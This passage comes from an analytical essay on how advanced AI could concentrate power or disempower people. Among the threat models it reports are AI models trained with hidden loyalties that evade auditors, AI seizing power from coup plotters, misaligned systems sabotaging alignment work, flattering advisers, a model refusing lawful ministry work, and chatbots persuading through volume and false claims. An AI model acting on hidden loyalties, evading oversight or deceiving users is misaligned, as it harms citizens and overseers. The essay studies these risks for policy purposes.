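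In *These Parchment Barriers*, Dean extends the argument to money. Taxes on other people's work pay soldiers and officials, so rulers have also needed willing taxpayers. A state that drew its revenue from data centres would need them much less. Dean leads a team at OpenAI, one of the companies whose leaders might gain this kind of power, and says he speaks only for himself.

Davidson and colleagues describe AI far more capable than any that existed when they wrote. It would surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers, and it would control robots able to replace soldiers. They make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power. In the scenarios they find most plausible, the leader at first wants only somewhat more power than the office provides.

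### Fifty officials and one order

Suppose a president gives an unlawful order that needs the help of fifty officials, and each refuses with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The chance that nobody refuses is about 0.5% (0.9^50). If AI agents that always comply replace forty of the officials, only ten people can still refuse, and that chance rises to about 35% (0.9^10), even though each of the ten is as likely to refuse as before.

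A single refusal may not stop a government. In 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy refused, but the next official in line carried out the order. The refusals still helped turn the public against Nixon, who resigned the following year. If the president in the example can work around as many as four refusals but no more, the order succeeds about 43% of the time with fifty officials and more than 99% of the time with ten.

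Officials don't decide independently, either. They read the same legal advice and watch what their colleagues do. Suppose each official refuses an unlawful order with probability 0.19 if it is blatant and 0.01 if it looks respectable, and half of unlawful orders are of each kind. The average chance of refusal is still 0.1, but now all fifty officials obey in about 30% of cases. With only ten officials, all of them obey in about 51% of cases. Replacing forty people therefore less than doubles the president's chances, whereas it multiplied them by nearly seventy when refusals were independent. Assuming independence exaggerates both how well a large staff protects the public and how much automation would weaken that protection.

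Developers can also train agents to refuse unlawful orders. But if all forty agents run on the same model, they will tend to obey or refuse together, so they provide roughly the protection of one very reliable official. In the original example, the model would have to refuse about 98.5% of unlawful orders to bring the president's chances back down to 0.5%. It would also have to keep refusing while someone tried different wordings in private until one worked, whereas a human official who received the same improper request ten times might tell a journalist.

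### Agents that obey one person

Davidson and colleagues don't expect AI systems to obey leaders blindly by default, because governments and armies will be under pressure to buy systems that follow the law. The danger is that leaders will push for loyalty anyway, for ordinary reasons such as speed and convenience.

In one of their scenarios, an army hurriedly buys robots to replace soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The country's head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't make clear which comes first when the two conflict. As a result, the robots will carry out an illegal order in some situations.

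This scenario is more convincing than one in which a tyrant commands an army of slaves, because it doesn't require anyone to plan a coup. It also shows why "follow the law" is hard to turn into an instruction. In a constitutional crisis, a court and a president may disagree about what the law requires. If robots stop whenever the law is unclear, they are of little use in a war, but if they obey anyway, a usurper can use them. AI systems may also have less context than a human officer. Whoever controls their information could falsely tell them that terrorists have taken over the parliament they are about to surround.

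Such loyalty would matter even more after a coup. Dictators have had to keep their generals content and had reason to fear general strikes. Davidson and colleagues think a ruler with enough loyal AI workers could ignore strikes and eventually replace even the supporters who helped in the coup.

### Hidden loyalties

An AI system could also appear to serve an institution while secretly working for somebody else. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims and act on them later. But Davidson and colleagues say that such deception was still basic and easy to discover in 2025, and that it took a lot of technical work. The hidden loyalty they fear would also need to be much more flexible than a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when it receives a particular input. The system would have to look for ways to help its secret master in situations nobody had foreseen.

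Davidson and colleagues think the head of an AI company is the person most likely to seize power with AI. Once AI systems do most of the company's research, the chief executive could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him or her, without any human employee knowing. That generation would build the next, and an army might eventually buy one of the later systems.

The plan depends on many steps going right. If each generation of AI had a 90% chance of passing on the loyalty undetected, the loyalty would survive five handovers about 59% of the time (0.9^5), and any failure might expose the plot. Davidson and colleagues reply that the later steps should be easier than the first, because systems that are already loyal would help with them. Auditors could test a model on huge numbers of inputs, examine its internal workings and search its training data. But they may have weaker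 AI than the company they audit, and the company may withhold the data, citing national security or trade secrets. Research so far has shown that hidden aims are possible, but it is far from showing that one could reach an army unnoticed.

### Exclusive access to the strongest systems

A small group could also gain power by keeping the best AI for itself. Davidson and colleagues use a forecast that by 2030 the largest AI company will have enough chips for about 10^23 calculations per second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI were as efficient as the brain, the company could run the equivalent of between a million and ten billion human workers. Even at the low end, one person could have a million expert strategists and hackers working for them.

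With such a staff, a plotter might design new weapons without hiring engineers who could alert the press, or hack into robots an army had already deployed. The plotter might not need to control the whole army. Davidson and colleagues note that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A head of state could also use the AI for slower methods, such as finding legal loopholes in the limits on presidential power.

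The resources behind advanced AI are already concentrated. According to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Nvidia accounted for 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. But these three rivals can watch one another, and owning chips is different from having the best model. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that no company earns as much as 1% of world GDP. Exclusive access to the best model would become much more likely if AI began to improve itself and the leading company pulled away from the others. Executives could also gain exclusive access within a company by keeping the strongest model to themselves on security grounds.

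### An estimate of 23%

In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (November 2026), the pseudonymous writer nonplus estimated a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

The figure should be lower for someone who doubts either assumption. For example, if the chance of superintelligence this century is 70%, and the chance of solving alignment in that case is 60%, the risk is about 10% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.23), plus any risk in the cases the estimate leaves out.

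Most of the 23% comes from routes that involve a head of government. The two most likely are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and the head of a democratic government joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes involving only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%. These are less likely, nonplus thinks, because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

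An autocracy that overtakes its rivals doesn't need a coup at home, since its ruler is already in charge. Rules for AI companies in democracies would do little to stop it. The risk of being overtaken also gives democracies a reason to hurry, and haste is one of the conditions under which Davidson and colleagues expect armies to deploy badly specified robots.

The figures have wide ranges and rest largely on personal judgement, since they combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. The post also appeared in the newsletter of Forethought, the research organisation where Hadshar works, so it provides little independent confirmation of the coups report. Its breakdown is more useful than its total because readers can see which estimates they disagree with. For example, a reader who thinks governments would notice a dangerous company too late would raise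 the 8%.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

A dispute in 2026 tested how much power a government and an AI company have over each other. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was negotiating the terms of a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense. Anthropic wanted to rule out the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted that it be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It would not let a private supplier dictate its operations, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026).

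Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth first proposed using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide its technology. Days later, on 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security. This label, which the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries, required military contractors to cut their commercial ties with Anthropic.

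Anthropic filed two lawsuits. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation on 26 March and wrote that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude", as The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports. At the time, the armed forces were still using Claude to support their bombing campaign in Iran.

On 27 August Lin made the block permanent, and Anthropic won four of its five claims. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it in public, and had blacklisted it without giving it a chance to respond. An internal Pentagon memo had cited Anthropic's dealings with the press as the reason for raising its risk level. Lin also thought the government's behaviour didn't fit its stated fear of sabotage. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation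 Is Illegal* reports that Hegseth had wanted to compel Anthropic to supply the same technology, and that officials were still discussing using its newer Mythos model. Lin found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to models once they were running in national security systems. She accepted throughout that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

Anthropic lost the other lawsuit, in Washington, D.C., which concerned a different rule for labelling a company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its decision, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority noted that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude, and thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would alter Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed. The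 judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but said the label depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

The appeals court said it did not disagree with Lin's conclusions, and the two rulings are compatible. Lin found that the government had punished speech, while the appeals court held that restrictions inside a product can be a legitimate security concern whatever the company's motives. The rulings differ more on how realistic that concern was. Under the September ruling, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but the rest of the federal government may still use it. Anthropic said it was considering seeking further review.

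### When a supplier refuses

The dispute was about a contract, but it is relevant to coups because Anthropic's two limits cover work that has needed large numbers of people. Autonomous weapons can replace soldiers. The number of available staff can limit mass surveillance. If an analyst needs an hour a week to go through one person's messages, watching ten million people takes 250,000 full-time analysts, any of whom might object or talk to a reporter. If an AI system reads the messages instead, those analysts are no longer there to object, but the system's supplier can still refuse to allow that use.

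However, one supplier's refusal is a weak check because the government needs only one willing supplier, whereas an order that needs fifty officials fails if any of them refuses. If there are three capable suppliers and each independently refuses with probability 0.5, the government will find a willing one seven times out of eight. The check becomes strong only if all the leading developers set the same limits, but then a few executives can overrule an elected government.

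Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call this problem normative centralisation. When a government buys an advanced model, it also gets the principles that the developer trained into it, and some authority over public norms passes from elected officials to the developer. This can happen without a dispute and on matters unrelated to war. Suppose a parliament legalises assisted dying, and the health ministry uses an AI agent to write guidance for doctors. If the developer trained the model to avoid any help with ending a life, the agent might refuse, or write guidance so cautious that few patients could use the law. Nobody would have voted for that result, and the ministry might not realise that the model's training caused it.

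The Pentagon's objection to Anthropic's limits is serious. Voters can remove a president but not the board of an AI company, and a company that can forbid surveillance could later forbid something the public wants. But allowing AI to be used for "any lawful purpose" protects citizens only as well as the law does, and a government that wants to misuse AI has some influence over what counts as lawful. It would be better for a legislature to decide whether the armed forces may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing. Its limits would bind every supplier and department, and citizens could debate them. Until a legislature acts, the only limits may be those that suppliers set.

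Americans could debate Anthropic's limits because the dispute became public. Lazar's publicity requirement would be harder to meet if a supplier and a department privately agreed on limits, or agreed to have none.

### Why a coup might fail

Sceptics can point to the courts, where Lin stopped the designation within four weeks and the government also had to defend itself before a separate court in Washington. Coups are also rare in stable democracies. A company trying to seize power would face its own government, its competitors and other countries, all of which would have their own AI unless the company was far ahead.

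Hadshar answers, in a passage Qureshi quotes, that checks and balances developed over centuries for people working at human speed, and may not carry over to AI. Davidson and colleagues calculate that an AI system which thinks ten times as fast as a person and never rests does a month's thinking in a day. In the 27 days before Lin's first order, it could have done more than two years' worth. A plotter would still need time to build robots, move them and persuade other people to accept the result, and courts could use AI to work faster too. Speed favours the plotter most in actions that happen entirely inside computers, such as hacking an army's control systems.

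The need for physical force is a stronger reason for doubt. Somebody has to manufacture, fuel and repair the robots, and guard the power stations that supply the data centres. Until machines do nearly all of this, a ruler still depends on people who can refuse to work. Davidson and colleagues accept that robots need significant technical progress before they could match people at every task, but reply that AI could help a ruler long before then by making surveillance, censorship and propaganda cheaper. This is plausible, but such a ruler would still need police to make arrests. If AI replaced only office workers, the number of people able to refuse would fall, but not close to zero.

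The plotters would also risk losing power to the AI itself. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *AI-enabled coups* argues that an attempted coup would make it much easier for misaligned AI to take over for itself. The plotters would have to trust the AI with seizing power and couldn't easily use people to control it. Davidson and colleagues likewise think the AI might take power from the coup's leaders after the coup had initially succeeded. This risk might deter a careful leader, but a leader who expected to go to prison after losing office might take it.

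### Rules, audits and several suppliers

Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, and to make AI research systems refuse to insert hidden loyalties. The September ruling makes coup refusals riskier for a company that sells to the armed forces, because the judges treated built-in restrictions as a valid reason for the Pentagon's label. A developer that added refusals voluntarily could lose the contract to one that didn't. If the law required the same refusals of every military supplier, none would lose business by complying, and the government would find it harder to call the refusals sabotage.

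Rules don't help if a chief executive can secretly get around them. Davidson and colleagues also recommend security strong enough to stop senior executives from using versions of a model without safeguards, and audits to check models for hidden loyalties. The audits are of little use unless the auditors can see the training data and code and have AI nearly as good as the company's. Giving several independent groups that access would make it harder for a plotter to corrupt or mislead all of them.

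Another proposal is for armed forces to buy AI from several suppliers, so that no one company controls every robot. Suppose each supplier's model has a 5% chance of carrying a hidden loyalty, independently of the others. With one supplier, there is a 5% chance that a plotter controls the whole force. With three, that chance falls to about one in 8,000, but the chance that somebody controls at least a third of the force rises to 14%. If a few battalions are enough for a coup, three suppliers are safer only if the remaining robots would intervene. Having several suppliers also wouldn't help much against a president who made all of them put the president's orders first. Davidson and colleagues propose a separate rule to prevent that: no single person may direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

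Some safeguards could themselves concentrate power. A government that inspects every company's strongest models learns what they can do and may gain access to them. Security rules that confine those models to a short list of approved users give those users exclusive access. Close oversight could also bring a head of government and a leading AI company together, which is one of the two routes that nonplus considers most likely. Davidson and colleagues advise against merging AI development into one central project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks, and they want legislatures as well as executives to have the expertise to oversee AI companies. Oversight split between a legislature, courts and outside auditors would be slower and more prone to leaks than oversight by a single agency, but anyone trying to seize power would have to win over more people.

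Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections while seizing power. They still think protections help, because some leaders will consider a coup only if they see a clear opportunity. They also think today's leaders have a reason to agree to limits while nobody knows who would benefit from a coup. That reason weakens once one leader or company is clearly ahead, so the limits would have to be agreed on early.

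Legislatures could also reserve certain steps for people. If thirty of the fifty officials in the example kept their jobs instead of ten, the chance that nobody refused would fall from 35% to about 4%. The officials would need enough time and information to recognise an unlawful order, and the authority to stop it, or they would approve whatever the agents sent them. Keeping people in these steps is practical in a tax office, where a slower decision costs some money. It is much harder in an army, because generals who fear that a rival army has already taken people out of its decisions will want to do the same.

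## Losing influence without anyone seizing power

A government that depends on its officials has to consider whether they will obey. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people influence society as a whole similarly, because institutions need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI took over these roles, humanity could permanently lose control of its institutions without anyone plotting to take it. Chan and colleagues call a similar outcome the diffusion of power away from humans.

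The argument has roughly six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them and partly because they cannot run without people's labour, taxes and consent.
2. AI systems will become better or cheaper than people at nearly all of this work, so institutions will stop needing people.
3. Competition will punish companies and states that keep people involved anyway.
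4. Institutions that don't need people will drift away from what people want, and people will find it harder to steer them back.
5. The economy, the state and culture affect one another, so a loss of influence in one makes losses in the others more likely.
6. People will end up unable to command resources or influence what happens to them.

The losses could be relative or absolute. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while people's share of spending falls from 100% to 20%. They can buy twice as much as before, but most of the economy serves other purposes. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

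### Steering and being needed

People steer institutions explicitly when they vote, boycott a company or go on strike. They also influence institutions implicitly, without deciding to. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a cup of coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply it because they want wages, and customers can buy it because they earn wages too, so the economy serves coffee drinkers without anyone ordering it to. States likewise built schools partly because they needed skilled workers, and extended political rights partly because they needed motivated soldiers.

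Explicit control often depends on this implicit influence. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers. An election removes a government only if officials count the votes honestly and soldiers accept the result. Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it. Its importance is hard to test because no modern state has ever managed without its people. The evidence has to come from states that need their people somewhat less than others do.

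### From millions of workers to five companies

Tax is the easiest channel to trace. Taxes on labour supplied 51.5% of tax revenue in the European Union in 2024, taxes on consumption 26.8% and taxes on capital 21.6% (European Commission, 2026).

Imagine a country that collects €100 billion in these proportions. AI agents then take over most paid work, and revenue from labour falls by four-fifths, from €51.5 billion to €10.3 billion. The government replaces the missing €41.2 billion by taxing five AI companies, which pay about €8.2 billion each. Before the change, workers could have withheld €8.2 billion from the government by stopping about 16% of all taxed work. Now they would have to stop 80% of what remains, while a single company could withhold the same amount by moving abroad, so the government would have good reason to listen to the company first.

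Raising the tax on wages would not restore the balance. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) uses a standard model in which owners of capital receive a share α of output and workers receive 1 − α. A wage tax at rate τ raises τ(1 − α) of output. At a rate of 40%, it raises 24% of output when workers receive 60%, but only 4% when they receive 10%. As α approaches one, the most any wage tax can raise approaches zero.

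Korinek and Lockwood suggest relying on consumption taxes instead. If AI systems later absorb a growing share of resources themselves, governments could tax AI capital directly, at around 4% a year in a simple version of the model. These taxes might keep the state solvent, but they would not necessarily make it depend on its citizens. If most people lived on government payments, a consumption tax would just take back some of the government's own money.

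The think tank ITIF (2026) considers the scenario highly unlikely, because displaced workers have moved into new occupations in every previous wave of technological change. It also built a model to estimate how far labour's share of income would have to fall before tax revenue fell too. Economic growth can offset a drop in labour's share. For example, if an economy doubles in size while that share drops from 60% to 40%, total wages still rise by a third. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) likewise finds that wages can rise as labour's share falls.

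Higher wages would not preserve workers' leverage, though, if the state got a smaller share of its revenue from workers. A few years of rising wages would not show that ITIF was right either, because Kulveit and colleagues sketch a trajectory in which wages rise at first and collapse shortly before automation is complete. The disagreement is about whether AI will also be able to do the new jobs. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people with more complicated ones, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over those as well.

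### What oil states show

Oil-dependent states are the closest existing comparison. Political scientists call them rentier states because they rely more on income from a resource than on their citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues say that citizens who pay little tax become less involved in politics, while oil money buys the loyalty of elites and the army. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) explains that Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the AI version the "intelligence curse". In their account, owners of capital could produce wealth by renting AI workers, much as an oil company produces it with few employees.

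*Resolving the automation paradox* observes that monarchs or a few oligarchs often control mineral-rich economies, which tend to have poor records on democratic freedom. It notes that Norway is an exception, a democracy that puts its oil profits into a national fund that plausibly benefits most citizens.

Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, so its example suggests that strong institutions can survive a windfall. This is encouraging for democracies that host large AI companies. But Norway's government still needs its citizens to work, pay income tax and serve in the army, whereas a fully automated state would not. Even an oil monarchy that can replace taxes with oil revenue needs people to serve as police. The danger from AI is therefore probably greater than the experience of oil states suggests if AI can replace people in every role, and smaller if it replaces them in only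 some.

The comparison fits badly for countries that import their AI. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, modelled an economy that pays licence fees to foreign owners of AI. Taxes on company profits, robots and computing power largely missed these fees. Only a levy in the country where the income arose, such as a digital services tax, captured them. A government in that position might have too little money to help its citizens, rather than so much that it can ignore them.

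### Would owners and voters keep control?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages but points out that somebody will still own the data centres. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the human owners of capital. If they earn wages, governments can tax those wages heavily. Davidson, who co-wrote the report on AI-enabled coups, calls these notes very rough, but Kulveit and some of his co-authors answered them in detail.

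Owning capital would protect the rich much better than everyone else. Suppose wages make up 60% of a country's income and capital the other 40%, and the richest tenth of people receive 30% of the wages and 80% of the income from capital. The other nine-tenths then receive half of all income (42% from wages and 8% from capital). If wages disappear and ownership doesn't change, their share falls to 20%. Davidson accepts that wealth and power would become concentrated in this way, but he doubts that the owners would lose control too.

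Kulveit replied that it is hard to know what to own while an economy is changing so radically, and that property rights are only as secure as the state that enforces them. A co-author added that a person who can still work can survive losing their savings, while a pensioner who loses a pension may starve.

Kulveit also thinks formal ownership can outlast real control. Britain collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how much it collects or what it spends. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was beheaded after fighting Parliament, and Parliament's supporters later overthrew James II. The history shows that a title can survive without its former power, but it is poor evidence that rulers lose power without noticing.

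Votes might protect people who own nothing. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many democracies treat them generously, partly because they vote. This is a strong counterexample to the idea that states look after only the people they need. But pensioners have working relatives, and they live in states that still depend on workers and human soldiers. Nobody knows whether a government would treat its citizens as well if it needed almost none of them to work or fight.

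Voters could demand that the government tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this moves the burden from the economy to the state. People would no longer be poor, but they would depend on the government for their living, which would give it power over them that it does not have now. Davidson proposes giving everyone a stake in the market and letting them spend only the returns, so that their income would not depend on a new political decision each year. Korinek and Lockwood also list broad ownership of AI companies among the measures governments could prepare early.

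*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) considers what could replace strikes as a source of leverage for citizens. For instance, each citizen might hold the right to a small share of the country's computing power and could refuse to rent it out. That would work only if the government and the AI companies couldn't take the computing power back.

### Advisers that tell the truth

Davidson's other main objection is that people who had solved the alignment problem would have honest and extremely capable AI advisers. These advisers would warn presidents and chief executives that they were about to lose control, and the leaders would want to prevent it. Because there are only a few dozen of these leaders and they deal with one another repeatedly, they could stick to an agreement to keep people involved, just as a small number of sellers can keep prices high.

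One of Kulveit's co-authors answered that political leaders already appoint bad advisers when good ones are available. Another thought that some leaders would knowingly accept a deal that made them rich and powerful for a hundred years and then handed everything to their AI. Leaders who agree that cooperation would benefit them may also fail to agree on how to divide the gains.

Davidson then tried to build the strongest version of the argument. In it, about twenty companies develop advanced AI, and hundreds more adapt it for customers. People prefer AI systems that flatter them, so companies sell those. People who want the truth become a shrinking minority, and everyone else hears their warnings as attacks. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected. He still doubts it, because an AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and a company's own staff would have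 strong reasons to want truthful AI.

Ordinary citizens could also lose influence even if their AI advisers are loyal. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that personal AIs with different users may struggle to coordinate, while companies and states can act as one. An honest adviser might correctly tell each of a million tenants that they would only become homeless if they refused a bad contract alone. The post concludes that people need something like a state committed to empowering them, but the concern is that states may not stay committed to this. Agents that helped tenants refuse together, like the advocates Lazar and Cuéllar propose, would solve at least part of the coordination problem.

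### Does the argument need misaligned AI?

Davidson thinks the most convincing versions of this scenario either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people in power. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite technical alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

Kulveit disagrees, but part of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. If an aligned AI is one that does what its developer wants and handles conflicts reasonably well, Kulveit thinks people could still lose their influence. If it is one that carries out what humanity would want after careful reflection, he agrees that the danger disappears. An agent could easily be aligned in the first sense and still weaken citizens. For example, a ministry might tell an agent to cut costs, and the agent might satisfy the ministry by closing the telephone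 line people used to complain.

Kulveit expects government AI systems to serve the institution rather than the person in charge of it, so that presidents and ministers eventually just approve whatever the systems propose. Davidson asks why these leaders wouldn't notice and change the systems' goals, and Kulveit's reply does not fully answer the question. Leaders who understand what is happening and can still give orders have both the motive and the means to intervene. The argument therefore explains much better how most people, who don't control these systems, could lose influence than how everyone could.

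Mild misalignment might change this, if AI systems represented people's interests poorly without seeking power. Davidson suspects that this state would not last, because sufficiently aligned systems would help researchers finish aligning them, while the others would sabotage the work, which is the familiar fear of AI takeover. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that even if a safe system existed, it might perform worse than an unsafe one, in which case competition would stop people from using it.

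The strength of that competition varies widely. A trading firm that waits for human approval may lose every deal to faster rivals, whereas a tax office has no rivals. Governments can weaken the pressure within a market by setting the same rules for every company. Competition between countries is harder to control, but voters might choose to accept the slower growth that would usually come with slower automation.

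### People who fight back

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse. People also notice what is happening to them, form movements and resist, as English textile workers, the Luddites, did when they broke machines in 1811–1812, and as farm labourers did when they attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička also expects AI to spread unevenly. The European Union's stronger protection of workers might soften the shock there, and the Communist Party's control over the Chinese economy would let it intervene in other ways. For the loss of influence to be global and permanent, it would have to happen despite all these differences.

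Davidson also argues that if the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another, and all three serve people fairly well today, they could just as easily keep one another serving people. A co-author replied that the feedback could run in either direction. That is true, but then mutual reinforcement alone cannot show that people will lose influence. Something else has to make the system serve people less well first, and in this argument it is the falling need for people.

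Resistance may also fail. Jedlička accepts that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and that current protests against AI are too small to halt its spread. Kulveit and colleagues add that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and suppress it. People have the most leverage while companies and governments still need them, but that is also when the danger is hardest to see. This weakens another of Davidson's suggestions, that society can wait and deal with the problem as it emerges.

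Jedlička thinks the mere expectation of advanced AI could cause serious conflict. People whose living depends on AI companies might defend those companies politically against people who had lost work or autonomy. Such a conflict could slow automation or give a government a reason to automate its police.

### Attempts to measure the loss

Researchers have proposed several ways to detect this loss of influence, but most are formulas and models, and none shows that it is happening. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and the share of popular culture it produces.

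*Memetic Capture* (2026) turns the last idea into an index. One component is 1 minus AI's share of people's attention in each field of culture, weighted by the field's importance. If AI produced 40% of the music people listened to and 20% of the news they read, and the two fields counted equally, this component would be 0.7. Another component compares the variety of AI-made culture with that of human culture. If human work were spread evenly over eight traditions and AI work evenly over four, this component would be about 0.67. Neither component measures who controls the work. A songwriter who directs every line of an AI-made song still has influence, while a human journalist may have little if they write whatever an algorithm rewards.

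*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models one person who relies on an AI adviser. Its measure is

disempowerment = what the person could have achieved alone − what the person can expect to achieve with the adviser,

judged by the goals the person had at the start. If someone could have reached 70 alone and ends up at 60, the loss is 10. A benevolent adviser counts as a credit, so a person can score well while becoming less able to manage without it. The model leaves out the possibility that the adviser changes what the person wants, which is central to the worry about culture. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies real chatbot users who hand over personal decisions, and it treats the gradual loss of human influence as a more permanent and structural problem.

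*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws the process as a flowchart in which capable AI spreads, displaces workers and leaves people unable to afford what they need. The flowchart makes the assumptions easier to inspect but doesn't test them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says researchers still need a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military systems alone.

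### Have workers lost leverage yet?

The available figures do not show that governments have become less dependent on workers. Labour's share of EU tax revenue rose from 51.1% in 2023 to 51.5% in 2024, and the European Commission reported in July 2026 that greater reliance on labour taxes was a main reason total revenue grew relative to GDP. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of US GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. But the tax figures predate most of the growth in agent use, and they measure what workers pay, which is only loosely related to their bargaining power.

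Workers can lose leverage before anyone loses a job. Suppose a strike costs an employer $1 million a day when nobody else can do the work. If agents can do 70% of it, the strike costs only $300,000 a day. The union is much weaker, although its members have the same jobs and pay the same taxes. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies and young people to invest less in skills that AI may soon make worthless. That would weaken workers further, even before the AI arrived.

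Some workers have bargained over AI while employers still needed them. American screenwriters, for example, demanded rules on its use in their 2023 strike. Jedlička thinks the people AI threatens now may organise more effectively than earlier displaced workers, since many are highly skilled professionals. The screenwriters' strike took place before agents were widely used, so it can't show what happens once they are. Better evidence would come from comparing pay settlements in occupations where agents do much of the work with settlements in similar occupations where they do little.

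### Many harms at once

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes another way disaster could happen without a single bad actor causing it. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. Bales argues that AI will cause several separate harms, including cyberattacks, disinformation, new weapons, unemployment and concentrated wealth. Bales also argues that these harms will do much more damage together than they would apart, and that the combined damage could be a catastrophe that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

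Harms from AI agents interact mainly by using up or weakening a society's ability to respond. Suppose a government can handle 100 units of trouble a year. It could manage a wave of cyberattacks that causes 60 units, or a wave of unemployment that causes 60, but both together would exceed its capacity by 20. If the unemployment also causes unrest that reduces its capacity to 80, the excess doubles to 40. Bales gives the example of Covid, which at its peak left Britain's health system with little capacity for anything else. Disinformation could make people slower to agree on what was wrong, and rich people with private hospitals and guarded homes might see little reason to act.

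Bales aims only to show that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to study, and deliberately concentrates on cases where AI's harms outweigh its benefits. Harms can also limit one another, for example if a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation that prevents several others. The paper therefore gives no reason to think that a polycrisis is the most likely result of all these interactions.

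Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario in which people lose their influence over hospitals, power grids and governments, even though these might work better than ever. In a polycrisis, by contrast, they visibly fail. Spare hospital beds and backup power stations would help a society withstand a polycrisis, but they wouldn't help citizens whose government ran smoothly and no longer needed them. A polycrisis could also lead to this loss of influence. Bales thinks that a society weakened by many crises might hand control to AI systems and be unable to take it back, fall under the control of a few people, or become an easier target for AI that seeks power.

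## How agents compare with single-user chatbots

People could also lose influence over public life through conversation alone. Hundreds of millions of people talk to a chatbot every week, and some of them talk about politics. A single-user chatbot answers one person, and Clatterbuck and colleagues describe its effects on society as largely filtered through people. Even so, the evidence suggests that chatbots, like agents, can harm whole societies as well as the individuals who use them. People are a poor filter for some kinds of influence, and an answer that harms no individual can still do damage when millions of people receive much the same one.

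### Persuasion by volume

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a position on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages about it with a partner for around 14 minutes, and rated it again. The partner was either a person or an AI system trying to persuade the participant, and nobody told participants which. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

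The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, were paid to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points more than the control chat did, ordinary members of the public by 4.7 points, and the AI systems by about 13. Afterwards, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by one point, which could easily be chance.

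The AI systems seem to have won by writing more. They replied almost instantly with nearly 300 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI systems to human length and speed, they did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Participants were poor at filtering out false claims, which is what the reader of a chatbot's answer is supposed to do. False claims persuaded them about as well as true ones, and participants whose partner made a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think the partner had made things up.

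In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control chat, talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21p, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7p. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

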